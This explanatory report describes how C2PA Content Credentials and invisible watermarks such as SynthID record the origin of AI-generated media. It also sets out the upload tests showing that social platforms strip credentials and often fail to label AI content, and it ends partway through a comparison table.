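# Social platforms' removal of C2PA Content Credentials and the limits of provenance labels

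## How Content Credentials work and how an upload removes them

Content Credentials are cryptographically signed records that software attaches to image, video and audio files. Each one describes the file's origin and edits, including any use of AI. Tests since 2025 have found that large social platforms commonly delete these records when users upload files, and often show viewers no AI label either.

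Information about where a media file came from, what tools made it and what edits it went through is called provenance. Two organizations that people often confuse work on it. Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 to promote provenance technology, and CAI publishes open-source tools for developers. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard that those tools follow. C2PA launched in 2021, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, and Microsoft was one of its founders, according to the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026). The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, lists C2PA's steering committee in its guide to the system (2026) as Adobe, the BBC, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft,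 OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic. Google, which owns YouTube, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, therefore help govern the standard for the provenance records their platforms receive in uploaded files.

### What a credential contains

Suppose someone asks an AI image generator for a picture of a flooded street. Before returning the JPEG, the generator's software creates a block of data called a manifest, the technical name for a Content Credential, and embeds it in the file.

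The manifest begins with statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. The standard defines 20 types, and C2PA (2025) explains that every manifest must include at least two of them: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a link to the file itself. For the flooded street, the list opens with "created" and the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which means that a trained model produced the content. This value comes from Digital Source Type, a vocabulary that IPTC maintains. A platform can label AI images automatically by looking for it. The manifest can also list ingredients, the earlier files or inputs that went into this one, including the user's prompt.

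The link to the file is a hash. A hash function takes any string of bytes and returns a short number of fixed length. If a single byte of the input changes, the output changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same output. The generator hashes the file's bytes, skipping the stretch that the manifest itself occupies, and stores the result as an assertion called a hard binding. (For JPEGs, C2PA recommends hashing the file section by section, but the logic is the same.)

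Next, the software compiles a list of all the assertions with a hash of each, called a claim, and signs it with a private key. The signature comes with an X.509 certificate, the kind that websites use for encrypted connections, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the key. The software can also add a trusted timestamp so that the signature can still be checked after the certificate expires.

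A chain of hashes links the signature to the picture. The hard-binding assertion contains a hash of the file's bytes outside the manifest, the claim contains a hash of that assertion, and the signature covers the claim. A forger who alters the picture changes the file's bytes, so their hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger rewrites the assertion to fit the new picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. Rewriting the claim breaks the signature, and only the holder of the private key can make another under the same name.

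A validator, the software that checks a manifest, works through the same chain. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, a manifest can reach three grades:

- It is well-formed if its structure follows the rules.
- It is valid if, in addition, nobody has changed it since signing, the signature checks out, and the certificate was in date and not revoked.
- It is trusted if, on top of that, the validator accepts the signer's certificate, normally because it traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

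The validator also recomputes the file's hash. A match shows that the file is the one the signer signed, but not that the signer told the truth about it, and C2PA does not claim otherwise.

Older metadata is neither signed nor bound to the image. Cameras have long written EXIF data (exposure, time, often GPS position) into photographs, and picture desks add IPTC fields for caption, creator and copyright. The Digital Source Type can also be stored in those fields, unsigned. As Young and colleagues point out, anyone can edit such metadata, so a prankster can erase the AI value from a synthetic image or add it to a real photograph. But because the metadata isn't bound to the image, software can copy a caption onto a smaller version of the picture and the caption will be as good as before. A manifest copied this way would no longer match the picture, which is most of the problem with uploads.

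### What happens on upload

The user now posts the photo of the flooded street. Platforms differ, but typically a server decodes the JPEG into a grid of pixels and scales the image to several sizes, perhaps for the feed, full-screen viewing and a thumbnail. It then compresses each version, often at lower quality or in another format, and saves it as a new file. The software copies metadata into the new files only if it is set up to do so. A content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies close to viewers, then sends the version that suits the viewer's device. These networks may strip metadata too, and IPTC warns publishers that they will probably have to configure their own to keep it.

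So the viewer never receives the file that the generator signed, which contained the credential. The credential can therefore be lost even if nobody at the platform decided to delete it.

A platform could copy the old manifest into the new file, but the file would then fail validation. C2PA designed the hard binding to match only one file, and it expressly excludes resized or re-encoded copies of the same picture. The validator hashes the new bytes, gets a different value and must reject the manifest with a mismatch code, even though the signature still verifies. A doctored image produces the same failure, so a viewer might well conclude that someone had tampered with a genuine image, which is arguably worse than showing no credential. Storing the manifest on a server and linking to it, which C2PA lets signers do, does not help because the validator applies the same test.

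What the platform can do is sign a new manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, in version 2.2, lays out the parts:

1. The platform validates the uploaded file and names it in the new manifest as a "parentOf" ingredient, meaning the file from which this one derives. It carries the generator's manifest along inside the new one.
2. It records what it did. The action "transcoded" covers both rescaling and re-encoding, and "published" covers release to a wider audience.
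3. It hashes the new file's bytes to make a fresh hard binding, and signs with its own certificate.

If the only actions listed are "published", "transcoded" and "repackaged" (a change of container format), the platform is asserting that it made no editorial change. If the manifest also names a single parent, the platform is asserting that the new file came directly from that original. Version 2.2 of the specification also requires an "opened" action whenever a manifest names a parent, which is hard to reconcile with listing only those three. Implementers would have to resolve this, but it doesn't prevent the scheme from working.

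A viewer of the re-signed picture gets two signatures. The platform's signature covers the bytes the viewer has. The generator's signature covers the earlier statements, including "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", and a validator can still verify it. The validator cannot recompute the original file's hash, because that file is absent, so the viewer relies on the platform's record that it checked the upload and then only resized it. This reliance is a weakness, but a smaller one than having no record at all.

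Re-signing also takes extra processing. In its implementation guidance, C2PA acknowledges that creating a manifest is "not a lightweight operation", since the software must produce a signature and may have to fetch credentials online, and it recommends doing so as infrequently as possible. A platform that serves every picture in several sizes needs a separate manifest for each size, because the bytes differ. In the same guidance, C2PA recommends against removing a manifest unless the platform replaces it with a link to a stored copy.

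Two other techniques, invisible watermarks and fingerprints, don't depend on a file's exact bytes. An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that a matching detector reads, and it can survive re-encoding. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from how a file looks or sounds and uses to find near-identical copies in a database.

### Why platforms remove metadata

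Privacy is the most defensible reason for removing metadata. The GPS position in a photo of a bicycle for sale, for example, may lead a thief to the garage. Kaspersky's *Do your online photos respect your privacy?* found that some online marketplaces strip metadata to protect sellers. Credentials can raise the same concern because, as World Privacy Forum notes, a manifest may hold a location or details about the creator. IPTC similarly defends the ability to remove credentials, arguing that forcing them to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their own files.

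Privacy justifies deleting a location, but it is a much weaker reason to delete the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", which labels media as AI-generated and identifies nobody. C2PA's standard allows a signer to redact particular assertions and keep the rest, so a platform that re-signed its copies could remove the coordinates and keep the AI label.

Platforms also remove manifests to reduce file size. A manifest can contain thumbnails and the manifests of every ingredient, which add a lot of data to a small JPEG. A company that serves the same image millions of times pays for every extra kilobyte. To keep files smaller, C2PA allows manifests to be compressed or stored externally.

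Default behaviour may explain more than either. The best evidence for it predates C2PA. In 2013, when photographers were complaining that their captions and copyright notices vanished from pictures they shared, IPTC members uploaded an image to each of 15 sites. They checked what metadata the site displayed, then downloaded the image and inspected the file. IPTC (2016) describes this procedure as an attempt to follow what ordinary users do. PetaPixel's *Study Looks Into Whether Photo Websites Play Nicely with Copyright Metadata* (2013) reported the results that March. IPTC's managing director, Michael Steidl, later sorted 14 sites by name for Apogee Photo Magazine's *PHOTO SHARE BEWARE*. Eight kept the metadata however the user saved the image, including Dropbox, Google+, Pinterest and Tumblr. Photobucket kept it in only one case. Facebook, Flickr, Pictify, Twitpic and Twitter never kept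 it.

IPTC repeated the exercise in 2016, again with 15 sites. Ten of them removed at least some metadata from downloaded images, and only Behance, a site for creative portfolios, did well at both keeping and displaying it. Some sites had improved since 2013 and others had got worse. Some removed the metadata only when they rescaled the image. Steidl suggested to IPTC that the sites' quality-assurance staff might not know that their software was doing this.

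These tests were small and gave each site a traffic-light score, and most of the services have changed greatly since. They still show that platforms were discarding metadata years before the public had AI image generators, so the practice did not begin as a way to conceal AI content. Enough sites passed for IPTC's *Photo Metadata Research* to conclude that keeping metadata through a workflow is "not impossible". However, passing was easier in 2013 than it would be now. IPTC was checking whether text fields survived, so a site could pass by copying those fields onto a re-encoded image, even though re-encoding would have broken a Content Credential.

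### Four ways for the signal to fail

When an AI-generated picture appears in a feed with no label, any of these may be the cause:

1. The generator attached no credential. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed them in AI-generated content, according to IPTC, but nothing obliges a person running a downloaded model at home to do so. The platform then has nothing to read and nothing to delete.
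2. The platform did not read the credential. The manifest arrived intact, and no software looked at it before the pipeline discarded it.
3. The platform read the credential and showed no label. It may have a policy against labelling minor AI edits, for instance, or may have put the notice in a menu that few people open.
4. The platform deleted the credential, so that nobody who views or downloads the picture can check its origin.

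Whether a platform deletes a manifest is independent of whether it labels the content. TikTok checks uploads for manifests and uses them to label AI content, and LinkedIn shows a small "cr" pin on images and videos with valid credentials. A platform can read the manifest at upload, store the result in its own database and still serve a file without the manifest. The label then exists only on that platform, and if a user saves the picture and posts it somewhere else, the second platform has no manifest to read. A platform could also leave the manifest in place and show no label, which would help hardly anyone except an investigator with a validator.

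Outsiders can observe only some of these failures. A tester can detect deletion by uploading a file with a known credential, downloading it and running a validator, and can check the post for a label. If there is no label, the tester cannot tell from these checks whether the platform never read the credential or read it and didn't display a label. A label doesn't prove that the platform read the credential either, because the platform may have based the label on an unsigned IPTC value, a watermark or a box that the uploader ticked.

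## What upload tests found on the major platforms

In 2024, the companies behind most of the large platforms announced that they would use provenance data. Their promises differed, which matters when judging the tests.

Meta moved first, in February 2024, when its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, announced that Facebook, Instagram and Threads would use IPTC metadata to label AI-generated images, as IPTC reported. TikTok went further that May, announcing in *Partnering with our industry to advance AI transparency and literacy* (2024) that it had started reading Content Credentials on uploaded images and videos and labelling AI content automatically. It also promised to attach credentials to TikTok content over the following months and to leave them on when users downloaded it. LinkedIn began putting a small C2PA tag on AI content the same year, and MediaPost's *LinkedIn Begins Labeling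 AI-Generated Content* said the credentials would remain after a download.

Google promised the least of the major platforms. Richardson (2024), its vice president for trust and safety, wrote in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that Google Search would show whether AI tools had made or edited an image, if the image had C2PA metadata. For YouTube, Google was only "exploring" ways to tell viewers that a camera had captured the footage. An unlabelled AI video on YouTube therefore doesn't break any promise in that post, though Google was already on C2PA's steering committee.

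The Verge's *This system can sort real pictures from AI fakes* (2024) found that X and Reddit showed users no provenance information for the photograph of Donald Trump raising a fist after the assassination attempt, even though it was taken with a Sony camera that supports C2PA. Facebook and Instagram checked uploads for C2PA markers, The Verge reported, but only to flag AI images, not to confirm real ones. Meta had also toned down its "Made with AI" label after photographers complained that it appeared on pictures with minor retouching.

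In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the policies of 40 popular platforms and found that just over two-thirds explicitly addressed AI content by the middle of 2025. Testing whether the platforms followed their own rules required uploading files.

### The first uploads, October 2025

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made one video with Sora, OpenAI's video app. They confirmed that the file had a Content Credential naming OpenAI as the issuer, then posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which they had to click into the video's description to find. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

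One clip is a small sample. A platform's upload software probably treats most ordinary videos alike, so one missing manifest is decent evidence that the platform routinely removes them. It is poor evidence of how often the platform labels AI videos, since a clip from another generator might have been treated differently. Not all eight platforms were breaking a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had less excuse than Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but had said nothing about video, or Snapchat, which appeared to have no connection with Content Credentials.

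A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that Content Credentials were one piece of the company's strategy and that adoption would take time. Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X did not respond, and LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record.

Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test the same month. Over three weeks, its journalists published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at only 55%. Among AI videos, TikTok labelled only those made with its own in-app tool, which seems inconsistent with its May 2024 announcement. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and another company's metadata is unlikely to explain those failures.

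Meta, Pinterest and TikTok gave Indicator background information. They did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn did not reply.

### Why a label depends on the generator

Alexios Mantzarlis repeated the test for Indicator in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what he posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA metadata to its output more consistently.

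Mantzarlis compared the process to a slot machine, but IPTC showed that much of it was predictable. Meta AI wrote the Digital Source Type value into ordinary, unsigned metadata. OpenAI and Google wrote the same value inside a signed C2PA manifest, and used different versions of the C2PA specification to do it. The platforms, for their part, looked in different places:

- LinkedIn appeared to read C2PA manifests and ignore ordinary IPTC metadata. It recognised everything from OpenAI and Google and nothing from Meta AI.
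- Pinterest appeared to read both, but could not handle the more complex assertions in Google's manifests. It recognised content from OpenAI and Meta AI and missed Google's.
- Instagram appeared to read IPTC metadata and ignore C2PA, so it recognised some Meta AI images.

LinkedIn and Pinterest may have tied at 67% because each recognised two of the three generators, and a sample divided roughly evenly among the three would give each platform about two-thirds. If Mantzarlis had left out Meta AI, LinkedIn would have scored 100%. The percentages in such a test depend heavily on which generators the tester picks.

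IPTC inferred from the labels which metadata Instagram was reading, so Instagram may have been reading manifests without acting on them, which would fit what The Verge reported in 2024. Metadata formats don't explain everything either, because Indicator found that the upload device also made a difference. An app that re-encodes a file on the phone before sending it could produce that effect, but nobody has established the cause. Still, the diagnosis suggests a simple fix. IPTC recommends that every generator write the value in both places, so that a platform that checks only one will find it.

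### Seventeen files on four platforms, September 2026

The most detailed test so far is in *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ten widely used AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. Before uploading the files, the researchers checked them with a metadata viewer, the Content Authenticity Initiative's public validator, OpenAI's verification tool for images, and Google's check for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google developed and other AI companies have begun to use. Fifteen files had at least one machine-readable signal, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark.

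On 21 September the testers posted the files publicly from an empty account with standard settings, and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. YouTube accepted only the videos, so there were 59 uploads in all. Platforms labelled 36 of them, or 61%. The table shows how many uploads each platform labelled out of those it received.

| Tool | Machine-readable signals | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
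|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | C2PA | 2/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| CapCut | C2PA | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Gemini | C2PA, SynthID | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| Grok | C2PA | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| OpenAI | C2PA (image also SynthID) | 2/2 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 0/1 |
| Runway (image) | C2PA, SynthID | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 | – |
| Meta AI (image) | IPTC value | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | – |
| HappyHorse (video) | Other metadata | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/1 |
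| Kling AI | Other metadata | 0/2 | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Luma | None | 1/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| Total | | 14/17 | 10/17 | 7/17 | 5/8 |

Eleven of the files had a Content Credential that the validator could read, and they accounted for 38 of the uploads. Platforms labelled 28 of those uploads (74%). The other ten uploads are the clearest failures in the study, because each file arrived with a readable, signed record of its AI origin and the platform showed viewers no label.

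Instagram labelled all eleven files. Six months earlier, IPTC had concluded that Instagram probably did not examine C2PA data at all. Either Meta has started reading C2PA manifests since then, or Instagram is recognising these files by some other means. TikTok, which has advertised its use of Content Credentials since 2024, labelled seven of the eleven and missed both OpenAI files. X also labelled seven, though it does not disclose how it detects AI content.

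YouTube labelled Luma's video even though it had no machine-readable signal. On the same day, YouTube did not label an OpenAI video that had a valid credential. An internal detection system that YouTube introduced in May 2026 may explain the Luma label.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts and repeated the four checks. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that the OpenAI and Google tools could detect remained, as one would expect of watermarks in the pixels but not of manifests attached to the file. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded files, both in ordinary metadata and as a Content Credential, so the next platform to receive the file can read it. TikTok had promised roughly this in 2024. YouTube left C2PA data in some files.

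The download check was less complete than the upload check. Ordinary users could download only Reels from Instagram and only images from X. The researchers had to download their YouTube videos through the creator's account, which may not give the same file another user would get. In the upload test, each cell in the table is based on one or two files, all from similar prompts, and all the posts came from one account in a short period.

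### Posts already in circulation

Controlled uploads are an easy case for the platform because the tester leaves the signals in place. People who post AI videos to attract views or to deceive may use generators that add no signals, or may remove them. To measure how much AI content has a label in practice, researchers have to find existing posts and judge by eye which ones are synthetic.

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #pope in June 2025, as users in Spain, Germany and Poland would see them. On TikTok, 58% of the AI posts in the first collection and 41% in the second had no label or other disclosure. On Instagram, the study found only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled. Creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok, so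 automatic labelling contributed almost nothing there. Of the posts that mixed AI and ordinary footage, 17% had a label, compared with 53% of wholly synthetic posts.

The field study by Rijsbosch and colleagues is larger and more recent. At the end of August 2026, they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen keywords related to risks that large platforms must manage under EU law ("war", "migrants", "politician"), and five to AI itself. Three of the researchers annotated a random sample of 500 posts, 400 of them from the risk keywords. They counted a post as a deepfake if it was generated or manipulated, realistically depicted something that exists or plausibly could, and would seem authentic to a viewer with low digital literacy who watched it once.

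The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them among the 400 risk-keyword posts. Of those 43, 14 had an AI label, which gives the study's headline figure of 33%. The abstract describes these labels as platform-applied, but the count appears to include some that creators added themselves, because the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart on X and YouTube. The share that platforms labeled without creators' help may therefore be lower. The sample is also small, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the 33% figure runs from about 20% to 48%.

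Among the deepfakes in the annotated sample with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views. When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, four of the posts had disappeared from Instagram or TikTok, and none had disappeared from X or YouTube.

Judging posts by eye also leads to errors. Pairs of annotators initially agreed on the deepfake label 84% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. They called a post synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. The platform had put an AI label on five posts that they marked as unclear or as showing no signs of AI.

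Across the full 10,722 posts, labels were most common on Instagram (34% of posts) and least common on X (5%). These figures include posts found by searching for AI keywords and don't measure how much AI content the platforms missed. Creators had added about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, a much smaller share than Stanusch and colleagues had found on TikTok a year earlier. Only 60% of Instagram's labels were visible without opening the post's description, compared with 82% on YouTube and all of them on TikTok and X.

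### Why the percentages do not form a trend

The overall results went from one platform in eight and 33% in October 2025 to 61% in September 2026, but they do not show that labelling nearly doubled, because the tests used different generators and covered different platforms. IPTC's diagnosis shows how much the choice of generator alone can change a score. Mantzarlis did not test X, which did worst in September, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test LinkedIn or Pinterest, which did best in March. Even Indicator's two audits, which come closest to a repeated measurement, seem to have used a different mix of tools, since the October test included TikTok's own generator and the March test was limited to three companies.

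The field studies measure something different, and their results are noisy. Stanusch and colleagues found unlabelled rates of 58% and then 41% in almost identical TikTok searches ten days apart, and TikTok's labelling is unlikely to have improved that much in that time.

In March, Instagram labelled 14% of images from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five files from the same three companies. Five files is very few, but the change is so large that Instagram probably improved. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC, but in September it missed the only OpenAI video it received.

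### What the platforms have changed

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. TikTok announced the move on 10 July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026), and C2PA (2026) announced it on 27 July. By then TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures. The success rate can't be calculated from that total without knowing how many AI items people posted. TikTok missed the OpenAI and Runway files in the September test.

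Rijsbosch and colleagues report that creators can remove a label applied by YouTube's new detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal. This seems sensible, since the detector will sometimes be wrong, but it also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels. The share of YouTube posts with labels was much higher among those uploaded after the system was introduced.

The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a case about the 2025 war, the board called on Meta to use provenance standards to give users details, at scale, of where media came from. It also asked for better detection tools and a separate set of rules for AI content.

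X had no specific AI-labelling measures in January 2026 apart from Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts, according to a UK parliamentary briefing that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. By August, X was applying AI labels automatically and letting creators label their own posts. Unlike Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, it had no explicit rule requiring creators to do so.

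## The coalition's response and the case for watermarks

Backers of Content Credentials responded to the October 2025 tests mostly by discussing whether platforms show the data to users. Andy Parsons, Adobe's senior director for content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, and predicted that more of them would show it to users in the coming months. Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair, told The Washington Post that users must have access to information about how content was made and with which tools, and that the industry had to keep improving its methods.

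Parsons was broadly right about display, which had improved on most platforms by March 2026. But neither statement included a remedy for credential deletion, which was still common in September. C2PA's standard does contain one, the durable credential, which a checker can find again after an upload has stripped the manifest.

### Recovering a lost credential

Take the AI-generated picture of a flooded street again. With a durable credential, the process would go like this:

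1. The generator's software hides an identifier, in effect a serial number, in the pixels as an invisible watermark.
2. It then hashes the file, signs a manifest and embeds it. The watermark has to come first, because it changes the pixels and would break an earlier hash.
3. It saves a copy of the manifest in a database, called a manifest store, under the same identifier.
4. The user posts the picture and the platform strips the manifest.
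5. A journalist saves the picture and gives it to a checking tool. A detector reads the identifier, and the tool fetches the stored manifest, verifies the signature and compares the hash in the manifest with a hash of the journalist's file.

If the platform removed only the manifest, the hashes match. Young and colleagues give such a match the same high confidence as a valid manifest found in the file.

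If the platform re-encoded the picture, as platforms typically do, the hashes don't match. The journalist knows that the picture contains the serial number of a particular signed image, but not whether anyone has altered it since. Young and colleagues rate this kind of match as low confidence and advise against showing it to people who might trust it too much. The journalist can still compare the picture by eye with the manifest's thumbnail, if there is one.

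If someone fingerprinted the original, the tool can also use the fingerprint to look up a picture in the store, even after the watermark is gone. The fingerprint also helps expose a watermark copied from another image, since the picture won't resemble the one on file. However, two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may leave the fingerprint unchanged. Young and colleagues therefore want a person to review possible matches, which raises storage costs.

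Someone also has to run the manifest store for as long as the pictures circulate. In the Microsoft scheme, the company that signs the media keeps the manifests. A journalist with an unfamiliar picture would need to know which company's store to search. If a small AI company closed and its store went offline, its identifiers could no longer be used to retrieve manifests. Young and colleagues leave open whether companies should pool their stores centrally or connect them in a decentralised system.

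### How an invisible watermark works

Many image watermarks use two neural networks. An encoder embeds a string of bits in a picture by making tiny changes across its pixels, so the picture looks the same. A decoder estimates the bits from a picture. Other systems embed the watermark while the model is generating the image.

Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, tested Pixel Seal, Meta's 256-bit watermark. About half the bits decoded from an unmarked picture should match the expected string by chance. The researchers counted the watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits matched. If each bit independently had a 50% chance of matching, an unmarked picture would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion tries.

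Across 500 AI-generated images, the average score was 50.2% before watermarking and 99.9% after. JPEG compression made almost no difference. After a simulated screenshot, in which the researchers shrank, compressed and enlarged each image, the lowest score was still 90.6%.

Detection is therefore a statistical judgement. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, describe its result as a p-value, the probability of finding a signal at least this strong in content that has no watermark. Whoever runs the detector chooses a threshold, and a stricter one means fewer false alarms but more missed watermarks. Unlike a digital signature, which should fail as soon as anyone changes the file, an AI watermark should survive the change.

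The main argument for watermarks over metadata is that a platform can discard all the metadata in an upload but has to keep the picture, and the watermark stays in the picture. The platform's engineers don't have to configure anything to preserve the watermark.

### How watermarks fare on real platforms

The September 2026 upload test by Rijsbosch and colleagues supports the argument for watermarks, since the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools could detect survived when most others did not. But the sample is small, as only four of the 17 files had a SynthID watermark before upload.

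*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) describes a larger check of images posted on X in late April 2026 that apparently came from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. OpenAI's checking tool found no C2PA metadata in any of 200 images but found SynthID watermarks in 36.

That is only 18%, but OpenAI was just switching the watermark on. None of the images posted before 25 April had it, but 36 of the 55 posted from that day onwards did. The other 19 may have lost their watermark, or people may have made them before the switch or with a different generator. Ali also tested 200 old photographs from Flickr and got no false alarms, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 1.8%.

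*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) usefully defines a signal's durability as the probability that a verifier can still read it after the changes that files actually undergo on their way to viewers, rather than after a fixed set of laboratory distortions. The results from X and the September test suggest that SynthID has good durability, but neither sample is large enough for a reliable estimate.

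Watermarks have had at least one prominent success. In July 2026, Snopes fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in a widely shared fake image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

In that case, fact-checkers had to run the detector, and most viewers never will. A watermark survives upload without the platform's help, but it produces a label in the feed only if the platform looks for it. In September, for example, TikTok missed images from OpenAI and Runway, although both companies' images had SynthID watermarks.

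### OpenAI adopts SynthID

As of September 2025, only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed invisible watermarks, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). On 19 May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID, a watermark developed by Google, one of its main competitors, to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface, alongside C2PA metadata. Ali's dates show that the rollout had begun almost four weeks earlier.

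OpenAI uses both C2PA manifests and SynthID watermarks because a watermark lasts longer but holds less information. It presents them as parallel signals and does not describe using SynthID to fetch a stored manifest. If a picture loses its manifest, the watermark still provides evidence that OpenAI's tools made the picture but doesn't restore the full signed record.

OpenAI also released a public tool that checks for both signals. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, since someone may have removed them. On 31 July the company extended SynthID to audio and let developers run checks from their own software. In October it extended its provenance work to text in the EU. The tool still can't check video, according to the European Broadcasting Union.

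On 6 October 2026, Google opened its own SynthID Detector to anyone with an account. A year earlier, The Washington Post had noted that neither company's detector was available to the public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google's portal recognises watermarked media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A picture in which it finds no watermark isn't necessarily real, because another company's generator may have made it.

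### Where watermarks fall short

Watermarks hold very little data. Pixel Seal's 256 bits can hold 32 characters of plain text, enough for a serial number but not for a history of edits. Young and colleagues add that detection errors increase once successive tools have watermarked the same file too many times.

Access is another problem. Anyone can write a C2PA validator because the standard is open, but Google decides who may use its SynthID detector and how. Its portal has daily limits and bans automated bulk checking, so a platform could not use it to screen uploads. Such restrictions have a security purpose, because attackers can learn about a watermark by studying its detector. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before a company opens a detector to the public.

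The ban also rules out using watermarks to measure how much synthetic content is circulating, which may be their best use. Susser and colleagues argue that watermarks are better suited to this kind of measurement, which resembles testing wastewater to track a disease, than to judging single items. Such a count could have helped the field researchers who had to judge TikTok and Instagram posts by eye, at least for content from generators that add watermarks.

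Detectors also raise false alarms. Google concedes in its guidance for the portal that this can happen in very rare cases. Rijo reports that Google's researchers measured a 99.72% detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate for a version of SynthID made for partners, so the portal's accuracy may differ. Google says people make a million verification requests a day across its products. If every file were unmarked, a 0.1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

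In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found five images shared by politicians that Google's detector had flagged as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said AI was not used. They might have had reasons to deny using it, but Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that at least some of the flags were wrong.

Google's Gemini chatbot, which can also check for SynthID, has given contradictory answers about the same file. The Intercept (2026) asked it repeatedly about an image the White House had posted. Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI tools, but in the third test it reported that Google's AI had not made the image. *Warning* (Schenk, 2026), an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes similar reversals over a video. The fault may lie in how the chatbot reports results rather than in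 the watermark, but an ordinary user can't tell which.

Unlike a manifest, a watermark has no signature to protect it, so an attacker who works out the algorithm could forge the mark on a real photograph to make it look synthetic. Skilled attackers can also remove even the best current watermarks with little visible damage to the picture.

### When the watermark and the manifest disagree

Suppose someone opens a watermarked AI image in a photo editor, adjusts the colours and exports it with a new Content Credential that lists only the colour adjustment. The watermark is still in the pixels, so a watermark detector reports that AI made the image, while a C2PA validator reports only that someone edited it. Neither tool checks the other's signal.

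Nemecek and colleagues reproduced this conflict with their 500 watermarked images. They signed one copy of each with a manifest that declared its AI origin, and another with a manifest that listed an edit but omitted the AI origin. Every manifest passed its cryptographic checks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public validator showed an image with the second kind of manifest as human-edited, with no mention of AI. It also showed a warning, but only because it did not recognise the researchers' home-made certificate.

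The researchers propose running both checks and flagging any file that has an AI watermark and a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI. This method sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including files made from compressed, cropped and screenshotted images. But the researchers had embedded a strong watermark themselves and knew which bits to look for, which made detection easier. They tested only one watermark, on still images, and did not try the method on any social platform.

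A false alarm from the watermark detector would also trigger the flag. An error like those Full Fact appears to have found could therefore put a press photographer with a properly signed picture under suspicion. The flag is a good reason for a person to look more closely, but it isn't enough to settle the matter. Jia and colleagues argue that checking systems should show when the signals disagree instead of merging them into a single score. OpenAI's checking service for developers does this by returning separate results for C2PA and SynthID.

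### Microsoft's comparison of the methods

The January 2026 Microsoft study compared signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, alone and in combination. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, and Jenks co-wrote the study, so the researchers have a stake in the standard, but they are frank about its weaknesses. The table gives their main ratings.

| Method | Resists forgery | Survives removal by platforms | Resists removal by attackers | Always available | Can give high confidence |
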